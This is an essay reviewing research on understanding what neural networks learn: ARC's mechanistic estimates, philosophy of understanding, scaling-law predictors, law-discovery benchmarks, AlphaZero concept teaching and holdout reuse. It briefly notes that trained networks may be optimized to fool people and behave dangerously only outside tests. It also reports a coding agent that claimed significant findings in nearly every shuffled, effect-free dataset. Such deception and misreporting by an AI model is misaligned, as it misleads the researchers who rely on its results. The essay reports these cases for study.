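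ARC makes an exception for data about the world. Someone has to count how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, because no one can deduce it from a network's weights. The researcher justifies the exception by arguing that training has optimized a network's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized nature in this way. That is a good reason to be strict about rare, dangerous behavior, which a network might show only outside tests, but a much weaker reason to reject ordinary loss forecasts, since there is little reason to suspect that a run's final loss is deceptive. Testing those forecasts on held-out runs seems good enough, as long as the new runs are not too different.

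### What ARC has shown and what it has not defined

ARC's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, when the weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve. The method estimates a network's average output by calculating statistics for the signals in each layer, such as their mean and variance, from those of the layer before. According to ARC, it takes less computation than random sampling to reach the same average accuracy across many random sets of weights.

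Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the method has to find. Hilton describes an experiment that tested ways to estimate how often a small trained language model, with one to four layers, would choose a particular token as its most likely output. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the correct answers came from a billion runs. A method that used the model's internal signals beat simple sampling, but inductive methods that sampled mainly from inputs likely to produce the token did best.

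Hilton says that ARC's researchers have no formal definition of "mechanistic". They can usually agree on whether a method counts, but their working idea of the term isn't precise enough for outsiders to check. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that they have no complete list of the kinds of structure a network can contain and no settled way to encode advice about them. It says that they do not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. ARC also hopes to detect when a network gets a good result for the wrong reason, but according to the same paper, nobody has managed to state this hope as a precise conjecture.

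*Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all the surprising results they have studied. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so a search like the one that trains a network could also find the explanation. He thinks this is less than 50 percent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

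The record of mathematics and physics is evidence for the first bet, but the sample is favourable. Researchers tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving, and a surprising result that nobody could explain may have attracted less attention. Nobody can yet apply ARC's standard to the training loss of a real run, because no mechanistic estimator exists for it.

### What a person can do with a theory

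Philosophers of science have mostly looked for understanding in people. Henk de Regt's account is one of the best known, and *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, by Boge and de Regt, applies it to neural networks. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation that fits the evidence, is consistent and is based on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. De Regt treats this test as sufficient and allows for others.

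Intelligibility depends on the people using a theory as well as on the theory itself. *Technological Understanding* (2025) describes it as a skill in recognising the theory's consequences, so a theory can be intelligible to one generation of scientists but not to another. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats de Regt's test as a complement to compression, since a good graph both condenses the data and makes it easier to see what would happen if something changed.

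The Chinchilla law passes the test. A reader can tell from it, without a calculator, that more text will never bring a small model's loss below a certain floor, that each doubling of the text helps less than the one before, and that increasing only the model size is wasteful. Someone with NCPL has to run it to learn any of this. Boge and de Regt conclude that such networks do not seem able to provide understanding in de Regt's sense, because their predictions are not based on a scientific theory and they are not intelligible models of the phenomenon.

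That verdict applies only to the network itself, and people can use the network for more than forecasts. For example, Zhang and colleagues queried NCPL and found an interaction between weight decay and optimizer that can be stated in one sentence, which anyone can use without the network. Krenn and colleagues call software in this role a "computational microscope" because it lets people see something that they then come to understand themselves.

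They also describe software as a muse, a source of surprises that lead people to new ideas. In one case, researchers expected a simulation of ammonia under high pressure to produce dense NH3, but it produced a stable crystal with alternating layers of NH2 and NH4. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a common process in acid-base chemistry. Chemists can now apply the principle to matter at high pressure without running a simulation.

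Krenn and colleagues found no case in which the software itself understood. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) summarises their two conditions for understanding. The software must recognise the consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, and it must be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert. NCPL has no way to meet the second condition. A language model that writes reasons beside its forecasts comes closer, but only if those reasons actually led to the forecasts.

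Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, goes further and says that something counts as knowledge only if it can be communicated to people. His Othello program, OLIVAW, taught itself the game well enough to play a former world champion, but it could not explain what it had discovered. This seems too strict as a definition of knowledge, since a program that plays so well has clearly learned something about Othello. It is more convincing as a requirement for science, where people need to correct one another, as Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the Chinchilla fit. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) warns that a scientific community could keep gaining knowledge while losing the ability to understand or challenge it, and a society in that position could not correct its own mistakes.

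The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent. On her view, people could learn from a network they cannot interpret if they had good independent evidence about what it tracks.

A case in Boge and de Regt shows how much this link matters. Physicists trained a network to compress and rebuild images of ordinary particle jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. They treated any image it rebuilt badly as a possible sign of new physics. In a test, the network picked out jets from top quarks. Another team then trained it on top-quark jets and tested whether it could pick out the ordinary ones, and it did worse than random choice. The network had probably just learned to rebuild simple images, and top-quark jets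 are more complex than ordinary ones. The team discovered this without interpreting any of the network's weights.

For NCPL, the link is fairly strong for weight decay, because separate experiments had already found the same interaction, but weak for settings that hardly vary in the logs. Sullivan's account explains better than de Regt's how a laboratory can learn from a network that stays opaque. But a strong link only justifies relying on the network. It doesn't let anyone work out the answer without the network, which is the ability de Regt's test measures.

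### Whether readable accounts exist to be found

If something is understood only when a person grasps it, it matters whether there are explanations people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behavior of an intelligent system, at least for systems within some "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form they can understand most of it. In both, people may take as much time as they need and use memory aids and other tools.

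The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for concepts that affect a network's behavior but that no person could ever grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the principle, and they leave the complexity class for others to define. They do argue that if even the weak form is false, the project of explaining neural networks to people cannot succeed. This is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it is not evidence that the principle is true.

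Boge and de Regt describe an experiment that shows how an unfamiliar concept could go unnoticed. Physicists trained a network to separate signs of a hypothetical particle from background events, using only basic measurements. When they reweighted the data to remove all information about the particle's mass, the network began to fail, so it had evidently been using the mass even though nobody had supplied it. The distributions of other quantities changed only slightly, and physicists without the concept of mass might not have noticed that anything was missing. This makes unnoticed concepts plausible, but mass is a human concept, so the experiment does not provide an example of an alien one. People may be able to learn even a quantity that nobody has named.

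ARC's first bet is that an explanation exists, perhaps one that only an algorithm can use, whereas Explanatory Optimism is the view that people could understand it. ARC could be right even if many networks are full of alien concepts.

A narrower kind of optimism has better evidence. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of training is already emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". They cite five kinds of evidence:

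- Theorists can solve some simplified cases exactly, such as networks that only multiply and add.
- Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, for example when their layers are infinitely wide.
- Simple laws describe some overall measurements, as scaling laws do for loss.
- Theory can explain how some settings should change with a network's size, which leaves a simpler system to study.
- Different networks often behave in similar ways and learn similar internal representations.

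They add that nothing about training is hidden, because researchers can record every weight and every update. They think the obstacle is complexity, which physicists have dealt with by describing averages instead of following every particle. Training loss is such an average, so it is a natural target for a theory of this kind. A good account of how the best learning rate changes with model size might also replace the part of NCPL that goes wrong on larger models.

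Simon and colleagues acknowledge that people still find training methods largely by trial and error, and they expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time. They also don't expect theory to explain everything a network learns. They point out that people turned to deep learning because it is very hard to write down a function that tells dogs from cats given only the pixels. I find their evidence persuasive that there will be some theory of training, but less persuasive that it will cover a full configuration, with a dozen settings that affect one another.

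### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, takes nearly the opposite position. He argues that the valuable abilities of a large language model are exactly those that no set of readable rules can fully capture. His main argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume that people can fully explain a language model.
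2. A full explanation is a set of readable rules that describes the model's behavior on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a program built from IF-THEN rules.
4. Experience has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof fails because "expert system" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it covers every possible set of readable rules, but in step 4 it covers only the systems people built, mostly by interviewing experts in the 1980s. The failure of those systems shows that this way of collecting rules did not work well enough, but not that every possible set of rules would fail, including rules people might extract from a trained network.

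Even a sound proof would not support Cheng's conclusion. It would show that no set of rules fully describes a model's behavior, but the behavior left out could be trivial. Step 2 also sets a standard that scientific explanations rarely meet. The Chinchilla law is slightly wrong about nearly every training run, and people have still learned a lot from it.

Cheng also argues, without relying on expert systems, that it is impossible in principle to write a skill down, because language, logic and mathematical formulas are discrete, whereas skills depend on many continuous quantities that affect one another. But formulas often describe such quantities. For example, the Chinchilla law's condition for the best use of computation is a one-line formula that links model size and data continuously, with the best value of each depending on the other. A neural network is also a finite list of numbers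 that a digital computer processes by fixed rules, so a complete written description of it exists, and the difficulty is the length of that description.

He also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that language models cannot explain themselves. The theorem limits which statements of arithmetic a formal system can prove. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a full description of itself. For example, programmers have written many programs that print their own code.

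Some of Cheng's argument still holds. Experts often can't state the rules behind their own skill, and the history of expert systems is good evidence of that. He also cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model it explains must be wrong about some inputs. This limits how accurate short explanations can be, but it doesn't show whether the errors will be large or fall on inputs that matter. Cheng still sees value in partial explanations, particularly for finding dangerous blind spots.

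He extends his thesis to any system that learns a complex skill through many connected parameters, so NCPL is a fair test of it. On the larger Marin models, the network alone did far worse than the refitted Chinchilla formula alone, and combining a formula with the network did only modestly better than the refitted formula. Most of the value there came from the formula, which people can read. The network mattered more for ranking runs with different optimizers and settings, and people have since described at least one of the interactions behind those rankings in a sentence. Nobody has yet described the rest, and neither Cheng's proof nor Explanatory Optimism gives much basis for predicting how far people would get if they tried.

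## Turning machine findings into formulas, words and lessons

Researchers have tried to put what a network has learned into a form that people can use without the network. They search for formulas, use the network to correct existing theories, teach experts with examples, and coin new words. Each approach loses some of what the network learned, and researchers can measure the loss when the finding is a set of predictions.

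### How complete a readable theory is

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a theory's completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that it captures:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a rule that uses almost no knowledge, such as guessing at random. A theory that predicts no better than this rule scores 0, and one that predicts as well as possible scores 1.

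The size of the error alone doesn't show how good a theory is, because outcomes are partly unpredictable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the work, that 55 percent accuracy would be striking for stock movements but very poor for the movement of the Earth. A leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95 percent complete despite a mean squared error of 67.38, so most of what remained was noise. The best model they used for how people imitate random sequences was only 24 percent complete. Researchers would need new inputs to predict lottery values better, while the existing inputs for random sequences still contain patterns that the model misses.

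The same formula can show how much of NCPL's advantage a readable law recovers. Take the single Chinchilla law as the naive rule, the separate laws for each optimizer as the theory and NCPL as the best predictor. With the errors that Zhang and colleagues report for the larger Marin models, the result is:

(0.0240 − 0.0211) / (0.0240 − 0.0168) = 0.0029 / 0.0072 = 0.40

So the separate laws are about 40 percent complete. Zhang and colleagues don't report this figure, which is calculated here from the published errors.

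The 40 percent is an upper bound, because a better predictor than NCPL may exist. If a predictor had an error of 0.0100, the denominator would grow to 0.0140 and the completeness would fall to 21 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues avoid this problem with a lookup table. With many observations for every combination of inputs, they can take the best prediction for each combination straight from the data. No training log contains many runs of every configuration, so a network has to replace the table.

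For models inside the fitted range, the separate laws are 33 percent complete when measured against NCPL. Measuring them against TabPFN, which had a lower error, has already reduced that figure to 31 percent.

Other choices matter more. Using the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, raises the figure from 40 to 55 percent. The Chinchilla law that Li and Liu refitted to all the training records reaches 49 percent, or 69 percent with the higher error they measured for the released network. Some of the shortfall also comes from missing inputs rather than the formula. Fudenberg and colleagues define the best achievable error for a fixed set of inputs, but the separate laws use only model size, data size and optimizer, so even a perfect law of this kind could not predict the effect of a bad learning rate.

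A high completeness score doesn't mean a theory is readable, since a big enough lookup table would score 1. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness. A good theory should fit the real data but be unable to fit most other imaginable data. The Chinchilla law is restrictive because it can't describe a loss that rises with more text, whereas a large network can fit almost anything.

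### Searching for a formula

The most direct way to get a readable law is to have software look for one. The benchmark SLDBench tests whether language-model agents can discover scaling laws. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version gave agents all the results of completed experiments in eight settings. An agent called SLDAgent, which searches over both formulas and ways of fitting them, found laws that extrapolated better than the established human ones.

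The second version has 30 harder tasks. In each, the agent gets records of small experiments and submits a formula, written as code, to predict the results of a hidden set of larger ones. The formula must have the same form for every group of experiments, such as each model architecture, but its coefficients may differ between groups. The score is 1 minus the formula's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the test average. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that predicts worse than the test average scores below 0.

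When all the small experiments were available, the eight agent systems had median scores between 0.72 and 0.75. A standard power law, fitted by a fixed procedure, had a median of 0.46. This comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which the standard law scored 0.8 or less.

The agents did much worse when they had to choose the experiments themselves. They started with a price list and no results, bought experiments in batches and decided when to stop. Median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of runs without a valid score above zero rose from 11 to 32 percent. Agents that bought every experiment did about as well as those that received all the results at the start, so the problem was which experiments the others bought.

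Agents preferred cheap experiments, which often can't distinguish one law from another. Suppose a model reaches a loss of 3.0 with 1 billion tokens and 2.8 with 2 billion. With D in billions of tokens, both of these laws fit perfectly:

loss = 2.6 + 0.4/D

loss = 2.317 + 0.683/√D

At 16 billion tokens, the first curve predicts 2.63 and the second 2.49. A third small run at 1.5 billion tokens would hardly help, because the two curves are almost the same there. Running more experiments is not enough either. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score and typically used only 4 percent of the budget needed to run all the experiments.

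These laws may be hard to read. The agents have to write an explanation of their law, but the score depends only on the law's predictions. One task has 5,575 groups, so a formula that fits on one line could come with a table of thousands of coefficients.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 118 open problems from six scientific disciplines, with real data and published formulas for each. Each proposed formula gets one score for its fit to held-out data and another for meeting scientific requirements taken from the source papers. The second score is zero if the formula hides a lookup table or uses too many fitted constants. Neither score rewards a formula for being easy to follow, as legibility training would.

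A fit score of 0.5 means matching the best published formula. Only two of the 14 models averaged above that, GPT-6 with 0.513 and GPT-5.5 with 0.501. A good fit was also weak evidence that a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one met more of the scientific requirements only 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem included a resonance peak that does not exist.

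Models may also have memorised the published formulas. Claude Opus 5.5 could write down 44 percent of them given only a description of the input and output variables. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the structure of a published formula for each problem, for example by adding a term to a law of earthquake shaking, and hid the new formula in a simulator with realistic noise. The model could choose which measurements to make, up to a limit.

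In the altered worlds, a model scores 0.5 for submitting the published form and 1 for recovering the whole hidden structure. GPT-6 averaged 0.72, but the next best, Opus 5.5, only 0.59, and most of the others scored around 0.5 or below. A model could average 0.5 by always submitting the published form, so these averages are little evidence of discovery.

The models also proposed better laws than the ones they submitted. Huang and colleagues scored the candidates that each model had considered, and found that the weaker models had proposed laws as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones. When a model made several attempts and chose one itself, it got only a small fraction of the possible improvement. A laboratory could instead test every candidate on held-out runs, provided it kept further runs for the final test.

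### A readable model with eight numbers

People can still find better formulas by thinking about the mechanism. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* replaces the training of a network with an imaginary process that is simple enough to have an exact formula. The process is a noisy descent into a bowl with infinitely many directions, numbered from the steepest to the flattest. A model with N parameters can move only in the first N directions. The loss then has four parts:

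loss = E + size term + unfinished term + noise term

E is again the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. Direction n starts with an extra loss of P/n^p. The size term is the total extra loss from the directions in which the model cannot move, those with n greater than N. This total is close to a constant divided by N^(p−1), the same form as the size term in the Chinchilla law.

The unfinished term covers the directions in which the model can move but has not reached the bottom. Each update multiplies the remaining distance in direction n by 1 − c/n^q, where c is a constant. The extra loss depends on the square of the distance, so after K updates this much is left:

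(P/n^p) · (1 − c/n^q)^(2K)

If c/n^q is 0.1 in a steep direction, 12 percent of the extra loss remains after ten updates. If it is 0.001 in a flat direction, 98 percent remains.

The noise term, which the Chinchilla law lacks, arises because each update uses only a small batch of text. For a given number of updates, doubling the batch size halves this term. But if the total amount of text is fixed, doubling the batch size also halves the number of updates, which leaves the model further from the bottom along the flat directions. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect a best batch size and can be used to estimate it.

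The full system has at most eight numbers to fit, compared with five in the Chinchilla law. One of the eight is for a layer normalisation correction, which matters mainly for small batches.

To test the system, its developers trained language models with up to 2 billion parameters. They fitted the system's law and the Chinchilla law to small runs, then used both to predict runs with up to about 1,000 times as much computation. The new system's average error was 2.5, compared with 9.0 for the Chinchilla law. On the small runs used for fitting, the new system did worse, at 2.8 compared with 0.8, so its better predictions for large runs don't come from extra adjustable numbers that fit the small runs more closely. For runs that varied the batch size, the new system's error was 5.6 and the Chinchilla law's was 9.8.

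The advantage depends on how far the laws have to extrapolate. At up to 20 times the computation, the two did about equally well. On a second family of models, with only a sixfold gap in computation, the errors were 2.9 and 3.7. The main set of models had a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens and read text in pieces of 128 tokens, so the results may not carry over to ordinary language models.

Unlike NCPL, this formula leaves out most of the configuration. It can't represent the choice of optimizer, such as AdamW or Lion. In early experiments, it was also more sensitive to the initial learning rate than real models were. The paper doesn't compare it with a network like NCPL, so its completeness is unknown. Like the Chinchilla law, it falls short of ARC's standard for a mechanistic estimate, and its mechanism describes the imaginary process rather than the network.

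### Using a network to repair a theory

A laboratory that already has both a readable theory and a better opaque predictor can use the second to improve the first. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, do this as follows:

1. Train a network on a large dataset without building in any theory.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same data.
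3. List the cases where the two make the most different predictions.
4. Have a person look for something these cases share, and add it to the readable model.
5. Repeat until the readable model predicts about as well as the network.
6. Test the new effects in fresh experiments.

Comparing the readable model directly with the data would seem simpler, but the largest differences are often noise. Suppose each measurement is the true value f plus noise with variance σ². If g is the readable model's prediction, then on average:

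(measurement − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

Only the first term on the right gives information about the theory. In a large dataset, the most extreme differences will mainly be cases with unusual noise. A network learns from many similar cases at once, so its prediction can be closer to the truth than the measurement is. Roughly, this requires the network's own error to be smaller than the noise. Agrawal and colleagues used the point where the network began to predict better than the readable model as a practical sign that this condition was met.

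Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which participants decide whether a self-driving car should stay in its lane or swerve when either choice kills someone. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their readable model gives each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a value and adds up the values on each side. It then subtracts a penalty from a side if saving it requires a swerve, and another if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. The model has 22 parameters, compared with over 3,000 in the network.

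The largest gap between the readable model and the data was misleading. In one dilemma, over 99 percent of 649 participants chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, but in the 44 most similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 percent chose to kill the people. The network predicted 17 percent for the odd case and the readable model predicted 12 percent, so the theory was probably not at fault.

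The readable model and the network disagreed most on dilemmas in which a person is crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal is crossing legally in the other lane. In one case, the readable model predicted that 70 percent of participants would kill the person, because its two penalties together outweighed the person's higher value. The network predicted 27 percent, and the true figure was 30 percent. To fix this flaw in the readable model, Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that people prefer to save humans over animals regardless of the lane or the crossing signal.

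After four rounds of such repairs, the readable model's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 percent, matching the network's. With the original model as the naive rule, the repaired model is 100 percent complete measured against the network. But a lookup table of what most people chose in each dilemma reaches 80.4 percent, and measured against the table, the repaired model is only 25 percent complete. The table's accuracy is inflated because it is tested on the same answers used to build it, so the true figure is between 25 and 100 percent.

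The team then tested three of the effects it had found through disagreements with a network. The new experiments had about 2,000 participants, and the predictions were registered in advance. When the choice was between a human and a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other people. They also blamed children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them, and 10 of the 12 predictions about this held. When there was no crossing signal, participants gave less benefit of the doubt to people they valued less, and all eight predictions about this held.

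The method loses any pattern that a person fails to notice in step 4, but the person can also reject a pattern that makes no sense. Agrawal and colleagues cite a network that learned to recognise which hospital a medical image came from instead of signs of disease. The repaired theory also gets longer. By the fourth round it included combinations of three conditions, which are easy to read individually but harder to remember together.

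The same steps could improve a scaling law, with some changes. Repeated training runs differ much less than people's moral choices do, so a laboratory could often compare the law with the runs directly. NCPL would be more useful for predicting the results of configurations that nobody has run. However, NCPL recommends learning rates that are too high for large models, and a person who adjusted a law to match them would copy the network's mistake into the law. Comparing a law with NCPL is safe only where held-out runs have confirmed that the network is right.

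### Teaching without words

Some of what a network has learned may be hard to put into a sentence but possible for people to learn from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. The researchers looked inside it for concepts that people might not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

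AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so its records contain both the line of play it prefers and worse lines that it rejected. Each position along a line produces a list of numbers in one of the network's layers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each of these numbers. They require that

v · (numbers for the preferred line) ≥ v · (numbers for the worse line)

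at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Among all the lists that satisfy this, they choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most weights to zero.

For example, suppose a layer has three numbers. The preferred line produces (2, 5, 1) and then (4, 5, 0), and the worse line produces (1, 5, 3) and then (1, 6, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the condition because the first number is higher in the preferred line both times (2 > 1 and 4 > 1). That number may therefore represent what AlphaZero is playing to increase. The researchers reverse the condition for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

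Many lists of weights could meet such conditions by accident, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They showed another AI system positions that fit the concept and checked whether it got better at playing similar ones. A random list of weights should produce no improvement.
- **Novelty.** They kept only concepts with information that appears in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, as seen through AlphaZero's own layers.

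The second filter is based on a comparison of 17,184 positions. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than grandmasters' games, although the human positions were more varied to begin with. This suggests that AlphaZero's games involve something human games lack, though someone may still have thought of it.

The researchers then found chess positions that fit each remaining concept and gave them to the grandmasters as puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would capture with a rook and continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but only this plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but say labels like this oversimplify.

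After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters matched its choices more often, and their comments indicated that they understood its plans. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues conclude in a 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that the knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The result is encouraging, but it comes from four people, and a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate learning a concept from getting used to a kind of puzzle. The filters also selected concepts that were easy to teach to a machine, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

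A grandmaster who finds such moves without a computer would come close to passing de Regt's test, which is to recognise consequences without exact calculation. But the knowledge stays with the person who studied the examples. Other players can't read it in a book, and nobody can dispute it term by term, as they could a formula. Learning it also depended on extraordinary skill.

A laboratory could try something similar with training runs. It could show engineers pairs of configurations that NCPL ranks correctly, let them study the answers, and then test the engineers on new pairs. It could measure how much of any improvement came from practice by having a second group study pairs with no such pattern.

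### Coining a word

Schut and colleagues write that in fields other than chess, passing on such concepts may require new language. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues try to create such language in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). Been Kim of Google DeepMind worked on both studies. Hewitt and colleagues invent words for talking to language models, just as people invent words such as "doomscrolling" for things they often need to refer to.

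A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to the model's vocabulary and collect examples of text that show a concept, such as flattering answers. They then train only the new word's embedding on these examples and leave every other parameter unchanged. If the training works, a user can put the word in a request and get answers with that quality. They report success with flattery, incorrect answers, text length and more complex concepts, and they can train several words together.

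The model can also generate a definition of the word. For a word trained on incorrect answers, its definition was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Such a definition could be plausible but made up, so Hewitt and colleagues replace the word with the definition and check whether the model behaves the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

People may still misunderstand a definition that passes the test. Some of the model's explanations contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that affect the model in the same way but that a person would see as unrelated. A definition built from them is in English and works on the model, but it would mislead a reader. To find out whether a definition works for people, researchers would have to give it to them and see whether they can pick out new examples of the concept.

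The method also needs examples that someone has already collected. Examples of flattery are easy to collect because people know what it is, but nobody could say which examples to collect for something like the extra variables of the double pendulum. A search like the one in AlphaZero might supply them by finding a direction inside a network and the cases that fit it. The model could then learn a word for those cases. People could use the word to refer to the concept and ask the model to use it, though they might still not be able to say what the word means.

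## Checking a finding that nobody can read

A laboratory that uses a coined word, or a network such as NCPL, can test whether the pattern behind it is real even if nobody can put that pattern into words. The checks range from a comparison that takes an afternoon to a mathematical proof. They catch different mistakes, so passing one is little evidence that a pattern would pass the others.

### Simple rivals and shuffled results

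The easiest check is to test simpler methods on the same held-out runs, such as the best readable formula, a few summary statistics, or a rule that copies the result of the most similar past experiment. Each of these has made a more elaborate predictor look less impressive. The refitted Chinchilla law did so for NCPL, layer statistics did so for a flat metanetwork, and copying did so for MLE-World.

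To test whether a predictor has found a real pattern, the team can randomly reassign the recorded losses among the runs, refit the predictor and repeat the whole evaluation. Any success that remains must come from chance or from a fault in the procedure, such as test results leaking into the training data. If the original predictor has found nothing real, the probability that it outperforms all 19 versions fitted to shuffled losses is 1 in 20. For NCPL, 19 refits would take between 133 and 456 hours on one graphics processor, based on Li and Liu's estimate for a single fit.

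The baseline predictor is trained on shuffled losses, and the shuffle has to leave known patterns in place. If losses are shuffled between small and large models, the baseline cannot learn that larger models do better, so beating it proves very little. Shuffling only among runs with the same model size and data size tests whether the original predictor has learned anything from the other settings.

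Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested AI agents that analyse data. They randomly shuffled the labels showing which participants had received the treatment in two published experiments, and added a fictitious treatment to the data of a third study. An agent running on GPT-6-Luna then looked for a "compelling, defensible finding" in each of 102 such datasets.

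The agent reported its results with p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. With no real effects, a sound analysis should find a significant result in about 5 of 102 datasets, but the agent reported one in nearly every dataset.

Comparing a predictor with rival formulas rules out only the explanations that somebody thought to test. The predictor can beat them all and still depend on a shortcut that nobody considered.

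### The best of a thousand worthless candidates

Testing many candidates and keeping the best can produce a convincing score by luck. Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each candidate answers at random. Each score is 50 percent on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The best score will typically be about 3.2 standard errors above the average, or about 55 percent. On 1,000 new questions, the same candidate will score about 50 percent.

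The team can manage this kind of luck by choosing all its candidates in advance. By a standard bound, about 2,100 questions are then enough to be 95 percent sure that all 1,000 scores are within 5 points of their true values. For a million candidates, about 3,500 questions would be enough.

The bound fails when the team uses earlier scores to design its next candidate, because those scores reveal part of the answer key. If the team takes the same 1,000 worthless candidates and reverses the answers of every one that scored below 50 percent, the candidates will match the answer key 51.3 percent of the time on average. If they then all vote on each question, the vote adds up these small advantages and will score about 79 percent on the questions already used, but 50 percent on new ones. A score of 79 percent is 18 standard errors above chance, so independent guessing would practically never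 produce it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed the same effect with a much more ordinary procedure in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out examples was over 63 percent, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 percent on new data.

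### A held-out set that can answer many questions

The safe remedy is a fresh test set for every round, but new test cases may be expensive, particularly when each is a training run. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst develops a candidate on the training data and submits it.
2. Thresholdout compares the candidate's average score on the training data with its average score on the held-out data, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
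3. If the two scores are close, for example within 4 points, it returns the training score. The analyst already has that number and learns only that it holds up.
4. If the scores differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out example can influence an answer, so the analyst cannot gradually reconstruct the answer key. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracy to within its 4-point tolerance. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

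The number of questions Thresholdout can answer accurately can provably grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. This guarantee holds only while few candidates overfit, meaning that they score much better on the training data than they would on new data. The number of such candidates can grow at most with roughly the square of the held-out set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives this limit as a reason for its own alternative.

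With the constants in the theorem, the guarantee needs about 7 million held-out examples for each unit of budget to keep 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95 percent probability. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments, and these worked, but the proof doesn't cover them. Training logs contain only a few thousand runs, and many come from the same sweep, so they aren't independent as the theorem assumes.

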